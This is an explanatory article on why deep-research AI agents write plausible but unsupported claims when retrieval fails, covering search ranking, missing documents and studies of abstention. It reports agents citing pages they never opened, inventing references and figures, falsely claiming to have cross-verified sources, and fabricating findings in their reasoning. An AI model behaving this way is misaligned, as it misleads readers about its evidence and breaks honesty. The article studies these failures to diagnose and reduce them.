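# How retrieval gaps lead deep-research AI agents to plausible but unsupported claims

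## How a deep-research agent works and where its evidence can go missing

A deep-research agent is an AI system that takes a question, plans searches, reads the results over many steps and writes a long report with citations. Its main component is a large language model, a program trained on huge amounts of text to produce more text. Google launched one of these agents under the Gemini name in late 2024 and OpenAI followed in February 2025, according to *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026). Researchers and companies now use these agents for work such as literature reviews and business intelligence.

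Readers normally assume that a deep-research agent has opened the sources it cites. *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where the agent had not. The agent was comparing how much rating agencies disagree about the same company's environmental, social and governance record. Its report listed six ratings for Volkswagen, including a B from MSCI and a 72 from EcoVadis, and cited a page on the carmaker's website as the "primary source". The agent's log shows no attempt to open that page, only failed attempts to open other addresses on the site. Volkswagen had the widest spread of ratings in the data, so the report's main comparison relied on these numbers. Fei and colleagues could not trace them and suspect that they came from search results or from what the model had learned in training. The ratings may be right, but the agent never checked them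 against the page it cited.

The agents in that study ran whole research projects, which involved coding and data analysis as well as reading. In the Volkswagen case, the error occurred in the reading. The evidence needed to support a claim did not reach the model in usable form, which is a retrieval gap, and the model wrote the claim anyway.

### From question to report

*Why Your Deep Research Agent Fails?* (Zhan, Fan and colleagues, 2026) divides an agent's work into rounds of planning, searching and summarizing. The agent first plans its actions, including how to word its search queries. An external search engine then returns documents, which the agent summarizes into claims. Those claims feed the next round of planning, and the last summary is the final report. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of the field, finds that commercial and open-source systems are converging on much the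 same cycle.

Designs differ in when the agent writes its plan. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (Hirsch, Wan and colleagues, 2026) examined Nvidia's AI-Q and ModelScope's MS-Agent, the two top open-source systems on a leading benchmark in May 2026. MS-Agent writes its plan before any web search. Planning this early commits the report to chapters before the agent knows whether documents exist to fill them. *How Far Are We from Genuinely Useful Deep Research Agents?* (OPPO AI Agent Team, 2025) gives an example of what can go wrong. A user asked for a review of twenty years of research on corrosion inhibitors for carbon steel, with statistics from bibliographic databases. Perplexity's agent planned 13 sub-goals and 11 chapters. It could not access the databases, but it kept the plan and filled the chapters with text the model generated on its own.

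Deep-research agents often split the work among several models. In the systems that Hirsch and colleagues studied, a searcher compresses web pages into summaries and snippets, a researcher turns those into notes with citations, and an orchestrator assembles the report. MS-Agent runs its searcher on GPT-5 nano, its chapter-writing component on GPT-5 mini and its orchestrator on GPT-5. The smallest model therefore reads the source pages, while the largest works from what the others pass on. Hirsch and colleagues compare this chain to a game of telephone, because each handoff can distort a finding or separate it from its citation.

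A long search also produces more text than a model can conveniently keep in its context. The simple agent in *Deep Research Comparator* (2025), a platform where people annotate the output of research agents, can summarize its own history, keeping what it rates as important, and continue from the summary. Any detail the summary omits is no longer available to later steps. The baseline agent in *DRBench* (2025), a benchmark of research tasks set inside companies, saves what it reads in a searchable store and queries that store when it writes the report. This second retrieval step can miss documents that the agent has already read.

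In *Self-Optimizing Multi-Agent Systems for Deep Research* (2026), the research loop stops when the orchestrator decides that it has enough information or reaches a preset limit on computing resources. In both cases a writer component then produces the full report, so the report can look finished even when the limit cut the research short. The agent's instructions also affect when it stops. The prompt in *DAGent* (2026) requires the agent to check its findings against documents it has opened and to resume the research wherever the evidence is weak. It also says to "Assume a discoverable answer exists and exhaust all reasonable avenues," which is reasonable advice for a hard question but prepares the agent poorly for one that no available document answers.

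### The index and the retriever

A search tool can return only what is in its index, the stored collection of documents it searches. For web search, the index consists largely of copies of pages that the search engine collected earlier. For a company's internal agent, it may be a few thousand files. A retriever ranks these documents, or passages cut from them, by how well they match the query and returns the top few.

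BM25 ranks by shared words. A document's score is a sum over the words in the query:

score = Σ IDF × f × (k + 1) / (f + k × (1 − b + b × L / A))

Here f is the number of times the word occurs in the document, L is the document's length and A is the average document length in the index. IDF, the inverse document frequency, is large for words that few documents contain, so a rare technical term counts for far more than "report" or "study". The system's operator sets the constants k and b. The constant k limits how much repeating a word raises the score. With k at 1.2 and a document of average length, one occurrence multiplies the word's weight by 1, two occurrences multiply it by about 1.4, and the multiplier always stays below 2.2. The constant b controls how much the formula lowers the scores of long documents, which contain more words of every kind.

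BM25 is good at matching names, model numbers and rare terms, but bad at matching paraphrases. The query "how often do chatbots make things up" shares no words with the title "Hallucination rates in large language models", so that title would score zero.

Embeddings address this weakness. An embedding is a list of numbers, typically several hundred or more, that a trained model computes from a text so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The retriever computes an embedding for the query and ranks passages by how close their embeddings are to it. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which treats each list as a direction in space and takes the cosine of the angle between them, so identical directions score 1. Such a retriever could well match the chatbot query to the hallucination paper. It can also confuse texts that mean almost the same thing but differ in the one detail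 that matters, such as two annual editions of the same report. Some systems therefore combine embeddings with word matching. *Agent Zero Memory* (2026), a long-term memory system for agents, indexes and searches its sources both ways.

Whatever the ranking method, the model sees only the top of the list. Zhan and colleagues, for example, built a retriever to check agents' claims against their sources. It splits documents into chunks of 15 sentences, drops those with a similarity below 0.4, re-ranks the rest with a second model and keeps five. The model that reads the results never sees the chunk ranked sixth. A retriever with no minimum score will also return its full quota when nothing in the index answers the query. A search's recall is the share of the relevant documents that it finds. An agent cannot calculate recall from the results because it doesn't know how many relevant documents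 the search missed.

### Hallucination, fabrication and misattribution

Researchers generally use "hallucination" for output that is nonsensical or unfaithful to its source material, which for a deep-research agent is whatever it retrieved. Zhan and colleagues distinguish two ways a claim can be unfaithful to what the agent retrieved, and found both in all six agents they tested.

A fabrication is a claim that nothing in the retrieved evidence supports but that the agent presents as something it found. In an example from the OPPO AI Agent Team, the model Kimi K2 wrote in an essay that the investor Duan Yongping's family fund had an audited annual return of 30.2% from 2003 to 2023. Duan invests privately and detailed results are not generally public, so the team concluded that the model had probably invented the number. Agents also fabricate references. In another report from the same collection,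 on AI in psychotherapy, the agent cited entries in the biomedical archive PubMed Central that do not exist and claimed to have cross-verified every reference.

Misattribution attaches a claim to a source that does not support it, even though another document the agent retrieved may do so. Fei and colleagues describe a geophysics case in which an agent cited research as evidence that mineral composition explains a seismic signal near the Earth's core, when the research explains the signal by temperature. The source was on topic and shared the right keywords, which makes this kind of error hard to spot. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* distinguishes such errors from citations to sources that do not exist. Checking whether a web address works can catch a made-up address, but someone has to read the source to detect misattribution.

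A true claim can also lack support. For example, a model might correctly recall the year a drug was approved and put it in a report, even though no document the agent retrieved gives the date. The same process could have produced a wrong year just as fluently. Zhan and colleagues check claims against the retrieved evidence rather than the facts, so their test would generally count this claim as a fabrication, although it lets common knowledge pass in an agent's intermediate steps. Hirsch and colleagues also identify a milder fault, in which the evidence reached the model but the report omits citations or gives an incomplete set, so the reader cannot see all the support for the claim.

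### Where the evidence goes missing

Retrieval looked like a remedy for hallucination because of how models store facts. Training spreads facts across the model's weights, the numbers it uses to compute its output. According to *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), facts stored this way are hard to locate, can't be deleted reliably, and can't be added without more training. A collection of documents is much easier to manage because its owner can inspect it, correct it, and add new papers the day they are published. A model with the relevant text in its input should also need to guess less, and its citations give readers sources to check.

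This process works only if the right document is in the index, ranks high enough, is current, loads in full and is then used in the sentence the agent writes. Each of these conditions can fail separately. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) draws on more than 150 papers to classify failures of retrieval-based systems. It has similar categories, including "coverage gap" for missing documents and "recency lag" for outdated ones.

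| What happens to the document | Example | Described by |
|---|---|---|
| It is not in the index | The agent reviewing corrosion inhibitors could not get into the databases that the task required | OPPO AI Agent Team |
| It is there, but the search does not find it | A review of gene transfer between species, meant to cover 2016 to 2025, relied mostly on papers from 2015 or earlier | OPPO AI Agent Team |
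| The stored version is outdated | A search tool returns last year's copy of a table of hallucination rates, and the report presents it as current | Hypothetical |
| It loads only in part | A paywall hid the data in a study of argan oil's climate footprint, and the agent substituted figures for rapeseed and coconut | Fei and colleagues |
| It loads, and the agent ignores it | An agent cited a 2023 paper on wear in metro trains, then estimated the metro market from a 2017 figure for high-speed trains | OPPO AI Agent Team |

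Some real cases do not fit neatly into one row. For example, the newer papers on gene transfer existed, but the published description does not show whether the agent's search tool could have returned them.

In the last row, the model received the evidence but failed to use it, so this is not a retrieval gap. Zhan and colleagues give this failure its own category, and *The Deterministic Horizon* calls one version of it "parametric override", in which the model answers from its weights even though the retrieved text is in its context.

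The right repair depends on whether retrieval or generation failed. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an AI system that wrongly tells an officer that insurance covers damage from a burst geyser, a household water heater. If the relevant text never reached the model, the fault lies in the document collection, the way the system splits documents into passages, or the ranking. If the model received the text and contradicted it, the fault lies with the model or its prompt. Two scores distinguish these cases. Context recall measures whether the retrieved passages contain what the answer needed, and faithfulness measures whether those passages support the answer. Low context recall indicates a retrieval failure, even if the answer is faithful to the retrieved passages. Adequate recall with low faithfulness indicates a generation failure. If both scores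 are adequate but the answer is marked wrong, the reference answer or the automated judge is probably at fault, and a person should check.

Both scores depend on a record of what the system retrieved, which a finished report does not include. From the report alone, a reader cannot tell whether the model wrote an unsupported claim because the document was never retrieved or because it disregarded the document. A correct conclusion can hide the problem altogether. In another case from Fei and colleagues, an agent found the study its task was based on, noted in its log that the design was replicable, and then used its own measure instead. Its conclusion happened to point in the right direction, and the automated scoring gave it full marks.

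## Missing documents: why a failed search looks like a successful one

When the document an agent needs is missing from the index, the search tool usually gives no sign of this, because it returns its closest matches whether or not any of them answers the query. The agent has to work out from the passages themselves that the search failed, and current models often don't.

### Why documents are absent from an index

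Paywalls keep many research papers out of reach. Al Kalbani, Schultz and colleagues (2026), in *Can Large Language Models Review the Scientific Literature?*, measured the effect using 102 articles that an earlier review had collected on the "Spanish plume", a weather pattern associated with severe storms in western Europe. They asked five AI tools to find articles containing the phrase. OpenAI's coding agent Codex found 42 of the 102, ChatGPT's deep-research mode 40, Gemini's deep-research mode 16, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code 15, and Anthropic's chat assistant 7. Gemini's report gave a total of 35 articles but named only 16, so its real total may be higher. When the researchers gave the two coding agents a university library login and the same prompt, Codex went from 42 articles to 82, and Claude Code from 15 to 79.

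Some barriers were unrelated to payment. The American Meteorological Society makes its articles free to read after a year, but its website blocked Claude Code's automated requests, and without the login that agent found none of the society's 11 articles. The site did not block Codex, which found 8. The publisher of the journal *Weather* provides the text of older issues only as scanned images, which a phrase search cannot match. Web of Science, a subscription database, indexes titles, abstracts and keywords but not the body of an article, so a search there can miss a sentence the agent needs even when the article is indexed. Web of Science returned 11 results for the phrase, while Google Scholar, which searches full text, returned 183.

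The open-access share of new research recently passed half, according to *The machine use of human beings* (2026), but most agents still cannot read the large subscription literature. *Rethinking the AI Scientist* (2026) warns that a system limited to open-access papers may miss about half of the relevant work, depending on the field. It cites a 2025 evaluation in which such systems found 39.5% of the relevant studies, compared with 94.5% for traditional comprehensive searches. Open-access papers cite and restate some paywalled findings, but an agent that finds the restatement still lacks the primary evidence.

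News publishers block AI crawlers, the programs that collect web pages for AI companies, mostly through robots.txt, a file that lists which pages each crawler may visit. Compliance is voluntary. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) compared these files on news sites that a media-rating organization rates as reputable or as sources of misinformation. Among sites with such a file, 60.0% of the reputable ones blocked at least one AI crawler, compared with 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The share for reputable sites was 23% in September 2023. If crawlers comply, the pages they miss come disproportionately from reputable sites.

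Many of these rules apply to crawlers that gather training data and may not stop an agent from reading the page during a search. *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) found that 10.6% of the top million websites fully blocked OpenAI's training crawler, but only 6.5% blocked the one that fetches pages when a user asks for them. Large news sites are stricter. According to Search Engine Journal, the firm BuzzStream found that 71% of 100 top US and UK news sites blocked at least one crawler used for retrieval or live search.

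Companies keep much of their research private, and *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) points out that agents cannot check a result against work they cannot access. Researchers also leave some results unpublished, especially when an experiment finds no effect. Searches can also miss sources because of their language or format. An index of English-language papers will not return a Korean regulator's report, and a text index will not return a figure mentioned only in a recorded talk.

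### Why a miss looks like a hit

Suppose a user asks how often a particular model invents citations when answering Portuguese legal questions, and nobody has published that number. The search tool still returns its usual five passages. One might give the model's hallucination rate on news summaries, and another might give a different model's rate on US case law. These passages share words with the query and contain percentages, so they look much like the results of a successful search.

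The retriever's scores don't reliably show when a document is missing. In BM25 with k at 1.2 and passages of average length, a word that occurs once adds exactly its IDF to the score. If a query has two words, each with an IDF of 8, a passage that answers the question and contains both words once scores 16. If another query has six words, each with an IDF of 5, an irrelevant passage that contains four of them once each scores 20. Any fixed cutoff that rejects the irrelevant passage also rejects the good one. Cosine similarity has a fixed scale, but a passage about one model's hallucination rate can still score high for a question about another's.

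The agent could still notice the problem by reading the passages. In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied whether models do this in retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), where retrieved passages are added to the model's input before it answers. They call the passages sufficient if the information in them allows a plausible answer to the question. Applying this definition doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so a second model can do it while the system is running. Gemini 1.5 Pro classified 115 human-labeled examples with 93% accuracy.

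Adding retrieved passages made the models of that time abstain less often. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1% of questions without retrieval and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100% to 18.6%, and GPT-4o's from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of this drop is desirable, since many passages contained the answer. But when the passages were insufficient, the models still gave many wrong answers instead of abstaining. Joren and colleagues suggest that any context at all may raise a model's confidence.

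The models also answered 35–62% of questions correctly when the passages were insufficient, partly because they already knew the answer and partly because some questions, such as yes-or-no questions, are easy to guess. A system that abstained whenever the passages fell short would therefore lose many correct answers. The study is a limited test of missing documents because the questions with insufficient passages were different from those with sufficient passages and may have been harder.

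### The same questions with and without their evidence

Chandradevan, Ghosh and Selvendran (2026), in *Search Engines Never Say No*, avoided this problem by running each question twice. Their search tool used BM25 to rank an index of 21 million Wikipedia passages. One run used the full index. In the other, a filter removed every passage from the articles known to answer the question (about 30 passages) and any other passage containing the answer. The tool then filled the list with the next-best matches, so the deletion could not be detected from the list's length.

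The questions came from two standard collections. Natural Questions consists of real Google searches, and HotpotQA questions require facts from more than one article. A question qualified only if BM25 could find its evidence in the intact index and no answer remained among the top 50 results after the deletion. Of 2,837 Natural Questions items, 257 qualified. The researchers used 300 of the 783 HotpotQA questions that qualified. They later scanned all 266,969 passages that the agents saw in the runs with deleted evidence and found no answer in any of them, so a correct answer in those runs could only have come from the model's memory.

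The test covered seven agents, each allowed up to eight searches per question. Every agent except Search-R1 was instructed to reply "unknown" if it could not answer. Search-R1, a small open model trained specifically to use a search tool, kept its own prompt. The table below omits one agent, an older model called Claude Sonnet 4.6, and covers only the runs with deleted evidence. "Ordinary" means the tool returned irrelevant passages as usual, and "refusal" means it returned a short message reporting no reliable results.

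| Agent | Tool | Natural Questions: abstained / wrong / correct from memory | HotpotQA: abstained / wrong / correct from memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary | 15.2% / 79.0% / 4.3% | 12.3% / 84.3% / 3.3% |
| | Refusal | 90.7% / 7.4% / 1.9% | 97.3% / 2.3% / 0.3% |
| Qwen3-32B | Ordinary | 21.4% / 69.6% / 5.8% | 41.3% / 55.0% / 3.3% |
| | Refusal | 99.6% / 0.4% / 0.0% | 100.0% / 0.0% / 0.0% |
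| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Ordinary | 15.6% / 50.6% / 14.8% | 40.7% / 48.7% / 9.3% |
| | Refusal | 34.2% / 37.4% / 17.1% | 80.3% / 15.3% / 4.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | Ordinary | 0.8% / 35.0% / 35.0% | 2.3% / 47.7% / 28.3% |
| | Refusal | 1.6% / 35.4% / 36.6% | 4.0% / 45.0% / 29.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Ordinary | 0.4% / 52.9% / 41.6% | 2.0% / 49.7% / 41.3% |
| | Refusal | 2.7% / 46.3% / 46.3% | 4.7% / 47.0% / 43.3% |
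| Search-R1 | Ordinary | 0.0% / 94.2% / 5.1% | 0.0% / 97.0% / 3.0% |
| | Refusal | 0.8% / 92.6% / 5.8% | 0.7% / 95.0% / 4.3% |

Some rows add up to less than 100% because some runs ended without an answer. The scoring checks for matching text, so it can mark a correct answer as wrong if the wording differs. Chandradevan and colleagues therefore treat the wrong-answer rates as upper limits, though this should not affect comparisons between the two tools.

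With the ordinary tool, every agent gave many wrong answers. In 65% of these hallucinated answers, the agent gave a span of text that appeared in an irrelevant passage it had just seen. The passage may not have caused every error, because a model could have reached the same wrong name from memory. But in a report with citations, the agent could still cite that passage, and a reader who opened the link would find the name or number there.

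Opus 5.5, the strongest model, abstained almost as rarely as Search-R1. With the ordinary tool, it answered 41.6% of the Natural Questions items correctly without any evidence, compared with 54.1% when the index was intact. Much of its accuracy therefore did not depend on finding the document. In a report, all the correct answers it gave without evidence would be unsupported claims, and it gave wrong answers even more often than correct ones.

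### A search tool that reports a miss

The study tests the refusal in the table as a fix. Instead of passages, the tool returns an empty-result code, the sentence "No reliable results were found for this query", and a note that the index may lack the information. The agent's instructions don't mention that this can happen. The fix requires no retraining and works with models available only through a company's API.

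Three agents, the two Qwen3 models and Haiku 4.5, complied. On average, their abstention rate rose from 24.4% to 83.7%, and their rate of wrong answers fell from 64.5% to 10.5%. In this first test, the tool had complete and correct information about which questions had lost their evidence, so it never refused an answerable question, and accuracy on answerable questions didn't change.

The researchers also compared different messages. These are the average abstention rates for the three compliant agents:

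| What the tool returned | Abstention rate |
|---|---|
| Irrelevant passages, as usual | 24.4% |
| Irrelevant passages with a low-confidence warning | 29.2% |
| An empty list | 79.4% |
| A code for an empty result | 79.5% |
| The code and an explanation | 83.7% |
| The code, the explanation and advice to try another query or answer "unknown" | 92.5% |

The warning did little because the agents could still see the passages and draw answers from them. The explicit advice had the largest effect on Haiku, raising its abstention rate from about 57% with the explanation alone to about 81%.

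Putting the advice in the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before the question, was less effective for these agents. Instructing them there to answer "unknown" unless the search results supported an answer raised their abstention rate only to 32.3%. For Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5, the system prompt was more effective than the tool's refusal. It raised their average abstention rate from 1.4% to 17.3%, compared with 3.2% for the refusal.

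For Opus, much of that gain came from withholding correct answers. On Natural Questions, the instruction raised abstention by 21 points. Correct answers from memory fell by 19 points and wrong answers by only 2. This is still an improvement for a report that promises a source for every claim, but the instruction did little to reduce false statements.

The experiment shows which agents comply but does not isolate the reason. Memory partly explains the behavior of the two larger Claude models, which kept answering from what they already knew. After a refusal, Sonnet 5.5 searched more before answering, while Opus 5.5 searched no more than usual on Natural Questions. The Qwen3 models knew much less, answering only 3–6% of questions correctly from memory. Haiku was between the two groups on both memory and compliance.

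Weak memory alone doesn't make an agent comply, however. Search-R1 recalled about as little as the Qwen3 models but almost never abstained. Chandradevan and colleagues attribute this to its training, which rewarded answers that exactly matched the reference and never rewarded "unknown". Refusals made it search more, from 2.9 to 4.6 times per question on Natural Questions. In 72% of the runs where it then answered wrongly, it fabricated a finding in its reasoning. For example, after the tool had refused four times in a row and returned no passages, it wrote "I found out that the father of Laertes is Polonius."

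### What happens when the tool has to guess

A real search tool has no record of which answers are missing from its index, so it needs a detector to estimate from the results whether a search has failed. Any detector will sometimes refuse a search that succeeded. Of the detectors the study tried, the simplest used 14 statistics of the BM25 score list, such as the top score and the gaps between scores. Another used a re-ranking model that scores each passage against the query. The researchers set the cutoffs for these two so that each falsely refused no more than 5% of answerable questions in a separate calibration set, and also tried a 10% limit for the re-ranker. The strictest detector used a language model to judge every passage, dropped those that could not support an answer, and refused if none remained.

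The results for Qwen3-8B show the trade-off. Each cell gives Natural Questions first and HotpotQA second.

| Detector | Unanswerable questions with at least one refusal | Abstention on unanswerable questions | Answerable questions with a false refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% / 0% | 15% / 12% | 0% / 0% |
| Score statistics | 16% / 37% | 26% / 26% | 5% / 7% |
| Re-ranker, 5% limit | 26% / 39% | 29% / 32% | 4% / 6% |
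| Re-ranker, 10% limit | 46% / 61% | 45% / 45% | 8% / 11% |
| Language-model judge | 61% / 71% | 54% / 57% | 28% / 34% |
| Perfect knowledge | 100% / 100% | 91% / 97% | 0% / 0% |

An agent that complies with a false refusal can miss a question it would have answered correctly. With the language-model judge, Haiku received at least one false refusal on 52% of the answerable HotpotQA questions, and its accuracy on them fell from 54.0% to 45.3%. Qwen3-32B fell from 32.0% to 24.0%. Qwen3-8B lost only about one point, probably because it would have answered many of the refused questions wrongly.

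Chandradevan and colleagues conclude that for compliant agents the detector is the bottleneck. That fits Qwen3-8B well, but refusals had little effect on Haiku. With the re-ranker at the 10% limit, Haiku received at least one refusal on 85% of the unanswerable HotpotQA questions, yet its abstention rate rose only from 40.7% to 45.0%. The number of searches probably explains the difference. Qwen3-8B usually searched once, so a single refusal left it with nothing to read. Haiku searched about six times per HotpotQA question, and each miss the detector overlooked gave it another list of plausible passages. Deep-research agents search far more often, so a detector would probably have to catch nearly every miss to change what they write.

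The test also used only short factual questions about Wikipedia and removed the evidence completely. On the open web, an agent might still find an outdated copy or a passing mention of the missing document, which could make the failed search harder for a detector to recognize.

### Tests on commercial products and multi-step questions

Commercial RAG products also differ in how often they answer a question when the answer is missing from their documents. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) collected one web document for each of 1,000 factual questions and loaded the same collection into three products. A check of the documents found that 18 did not contain the answer. The study kept these accidental gaps as a test and asked each of the 18 questions three times, for 54 trials per product. CustomGPT.ai's product answered in 16.7% of those trials, OpenAI's in 22.2% and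 Google's Gemini in 98.1%.

Ordinary accuracy scores would not have revealed this. Across the full question set, the products were correct 97–98% of the time when they answered, and Gemini had the highest overall accuracy because it answered almost everything. Even when the answer was missing, 33 of its 53 responses were correct. The researchers suspect that the same behavior would produce far more false statements on private company documents, where a model's memory would be of little help, but they didn't test this.

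They also propose a score that penalizes wrong answers. A correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses k points and an abstention scores 0. An answer with probability p of being correct has an expected score of p − k(1 − p), so a system should answer only if p is above k / (k + 1). That threshold is 80% when k is 4 and 0% when k is 0, as in ordinary accuracy scoring, where a guess can't lower the score. Gemini ranked second of the three products when k was 1 and last when k was 9.

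The logs suggest that the lack of a signal for failed searches matters here too. When CustomGPT.ai's product abstained on questions whose answers were in the collection, its retrieval had returned no citations 89% of the time. Gemini's retrieval attached passages to nearly every request, and the product almost never abstained. The comparison is limited because all three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, 18 questions is a small sample, and the Gemini product ran on one of Google's lighter models. Still, the gap between Gemini and the other two is too large to be due to chance.

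*Prompt-Based Abstention Fails Under Misleading Context* (Setiawan, 2026) seems to conflict with Qwen3-8B's results, since it found that small models abstain reliably when evidence is missing. But with explicit instructions to abstain, the models still answered 41.6% of questions when a passage had been edited to support a wrong answer, and 63% of those answers repeated the planted error. The difference from Qwen3-8B's results may come from the instructions and from what replaces the missing evidence. A model may recognize that it has no evidence but fail to recognize that plausible passages are the wrong evidence, and ordinary search tools almost always return plausible passages.

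Questions with several steps give an agent more chances to go wrong. *HopRefusalBench* (Xie, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on 889 such questions, each with one step that cannot be answered. That step rests on a flaw such as a false assumption or an unknowable future fact, so no document could fix it. The best model, Qwen3.5-397B, declined for the right reason only 42.9% of the time. Its rate was 55.4% when the flawed step came last, but about 30% when it came earlier. Later sections of a long report often depend in the same way on a number that an earlier search failed to find.

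Searching often made the models worse at declining to answer. Depending on the model, adding a search tool reversed 20.4–67.3% of the correct refusals made without one. One question was about the most valuable sports team in the league where Bo Jackson "currently plays". Without search, the model Kimi K2.5 correctly objected that Jackson had retired. After seven searches, it found that Jackson was an ambassador for the Chicago White Sox, treated this as playing for the team, and answered the question.

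Some models avoided false answers without recognizing the flaw in the question. Qwen3.6-27B answered as if the question were valid only 26.1% of the time, but another 54.8% of the time it used up all eight searches without answering. GPT-5.4 almost never ran out of searches, and it gave an unfounded answer 72.7% of the time. A deep-research agent that must deliver a report even when its searches run out may give an unfounded answer where Qwen3.6-27B gave none.

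An earlier study by Apple and Duke University, *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues, 2026), found a similar drawback on simpler questions. Search raised average accuracy on answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but reduced correct abstention on unanswerable ones from 54.7% to 47.7%. Within one family of OpenAI models, the deep-research version abstained correctly least often. Abstention improved when the search results included a passage indicating that the question had no answer. Such passages may exist for a famous unsolved problem, but there is rarely a page stating that a particular report is missing from an index.

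## Weak retrieval: documents that exist but never reach the agent

An agent can write its report without the right document even when the index contains it. The query may use different words from the document, or the document may rank just below the results that the tool returns. The agent may also settle on a wrong lead too early, or see the document in the results and never open it. As when the document is missing from the index, the agent then has a list of plausible passages and no sign that anything better exists.

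### What changes when only the retriever changes

Measuring how much a retriever matters requires a fixed index and a list of the documents needed for each question. *BrowseComp-Plus* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) provides both. It combines 830 hard, short-answer questions from BrowseComp, an OpenAI benchmark, with an index of 100,195 web documents. Human annotators confirmed which documents support each answer, an average of 6.1 per question. The researchers ran the same models with BM25 and with an embedding retriever, Qwen3-Embedding-8B. Each search returned the first 512 tokens (words or pieces of words) of the five top-ranked documents.

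| Model | Accuracy: BM25 / embeddings | Evidence documents found: BM25 / embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.9% / 70.1% | 61.7% / 79.0% |
| o3 | 49.3% / 63.5% | 56.6% / 73.2% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 15.5% / 36.1% | 23.0% / 50.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 14.3% / 36.8% | 21.3% / 47.3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 14.6% / 35.4% | 16.4% / 36.9% |

The three weakest models more than doubled their accuracy when only the retriever changed. GPT-4.1 answered 93.5% of the questions correctly when given all the evidence documents in its input, so it could use the evidence but rarely found it.

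BM25 did badly partly because BrowseComp questions describe people and events indirectly and share few distinctive words with the documents that answer them. With the full question as the query, BM25's top five results contained 1.2% of the evidence documents, and its top 1,000 contained 13.7%. The embedding retriever's top five contained 14.5%, and its top 1,000 contained 76.7%.

However, much of BM25's disadvantage came from its settings. Hsu, Yang and Lin (2026), in *Rethinking Agentic Search with Pi-Serini*, ran newer models on the same questions and raised the constant k from 0.9 to 25 and b from 0.4 to 1. In a document of average length, ten occurrences of a query word count 1.7 times as much as one when k is 0.9, and 7.4 times as much when k is 25. The higher k therefore favors pages about the topic over pages that mention it in passing. In a test of GPT-5.4 on 100 questions, the new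 settings raised the share of evidence documents that appeared in the search results from 84.6% to 95.7%, and accuracy from 64% to 82%.

They also varied how many documents each search kept. With five, the results contained 70.5% of the evidence documents. This rose to 86.2% with 100 and 95.8% with 1,000. The agent saw five excerpts at first and could page through the rest, but GPT-5.4 did so only about once per question. It never saw excerpts from more than 74.7% of the evidence documents, however many documents each search kept.

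Results from other tests differ on which kind of retriever is better. In *SAGE* (2026), another benchmark for research agents, BM25 beat embedding retrievers built on language models. One suggested reason for the difference is that BrowseComp-Plus has shorter documents and its embedding retriever reads only the first 4,096 tokens of each, which helps when the answer comes early. *Revisiting Text Ranking in Deep Research* (2026) found that a well-configured BM25 performed best in most cases even on BrowseComp-Plus, and that re-ranking the results with a second model raised accuracy and reduced the number of searches.

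### Queries that go in the wrong direction

In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) kept the BrowseComp-Plus documents and the embedding retriever fixed and varied the model that writes the queries. The six agents found between 52.0% and 78.7% of the documents that contain the answers, and their accuracy ranged from 38.0% to 74.1%. The least accurate agent, gpt-oss-120b, searched the most, with a median of 33 searches per question, compared with 14 for the most accurate, GLM 5.1.

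For five of the six agents, 52–64% of the errors came from runs in which the agent found no document containing the answer. In most of those runs, it found no relevant document at all. Continuing to search rarely helped. Runs that ended in a wrong answer were about two to three times as long as successful ones, but agents usually found evidence early or not at all.

On 366 questions, some agents found a document containing the answer and others did not. Those that found one answered correctly 73.8% of the time, compared with 2.2% for the others. Both rates cover the same questions, so question difficulty cannot explain the gap, although a more capable model may be better at both searching and answering.

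One question shows how an agent can narrow its search too early. To name the correct bird, the agent first had to identify a state from clues such as its population growth and the year its governor married. The state was Idaho, and the bird was the mountain bluebird. GLM 5.1 misread a clue about a neighboring country and committed to Uttarakhand in India. It then explained away the clues that did not fit and reported the Himalayan monal. Kimi K2.6 checked one candidate state after another and reached Idaho with about the same number of searches as GLM 5.1.

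In the cases Hsu and colleagues examined, Claude Opus 4.7 often kept searching within a weak hypothesis, which they call "premature branch commitment", while GPT-5.5 dropped the hypothesis and returned to the original clues. GPT-5.5 answered 83.1% of the questions correctly and Opus 4.7 answered 69.8%, but the researchers did not measure how much of that gap premature commitment explains.

Some documents are hard to find however the query is worded, because they help with a question without resembling it. In *ScholarCatalyst*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked lead authors which earlier papers had advanced, or could have advanced, the projects behind 207 computer science papers. This produced 894 research questions, each worded as it stood before the project's main findings. Search systems then had to find the credited papers among about 191,000, searching only literature that predated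 each project.

The best embedding retriever, given the question as written, placed 48% of the credited papers in its top 20 results. The best agent in the main test, built on GPT-4.1, reached 42%, even though it could reword its queries and search again. About half of the credited papers did not appear in any search during an agent's run. The first search, which used the question as written, returned about two-thirds of the credited papers that agents saw, so the later searches added only about a third.

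Follow-up queries sometimes drifted off topic. On a question about how AI agents can use past experience, the GPT-4.1 agent moved on to general queries about transfer learning. It found none of the four credited papers, although three were in the retriever's top 30 results for the original question.

On 100 questions, automatically expanding the query or splitting it into several did not consistently improve retrieval, and searching with invented abstracts roughly halved recall. Papers that the authors had rejected were at least as similar to the questions as the ones they credited, so wording was not the main obstacle.

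This task is harder than looking up a published number, and the authors' judgments benefit from hindsight. Kim and colleagues used older models for the main test so that the models could not have seen the finished papers in training. Claude Fable 5.1, which may have seen them, still placed only 51% of the credited papers in its top 20.

### Documents that agents find and then drop

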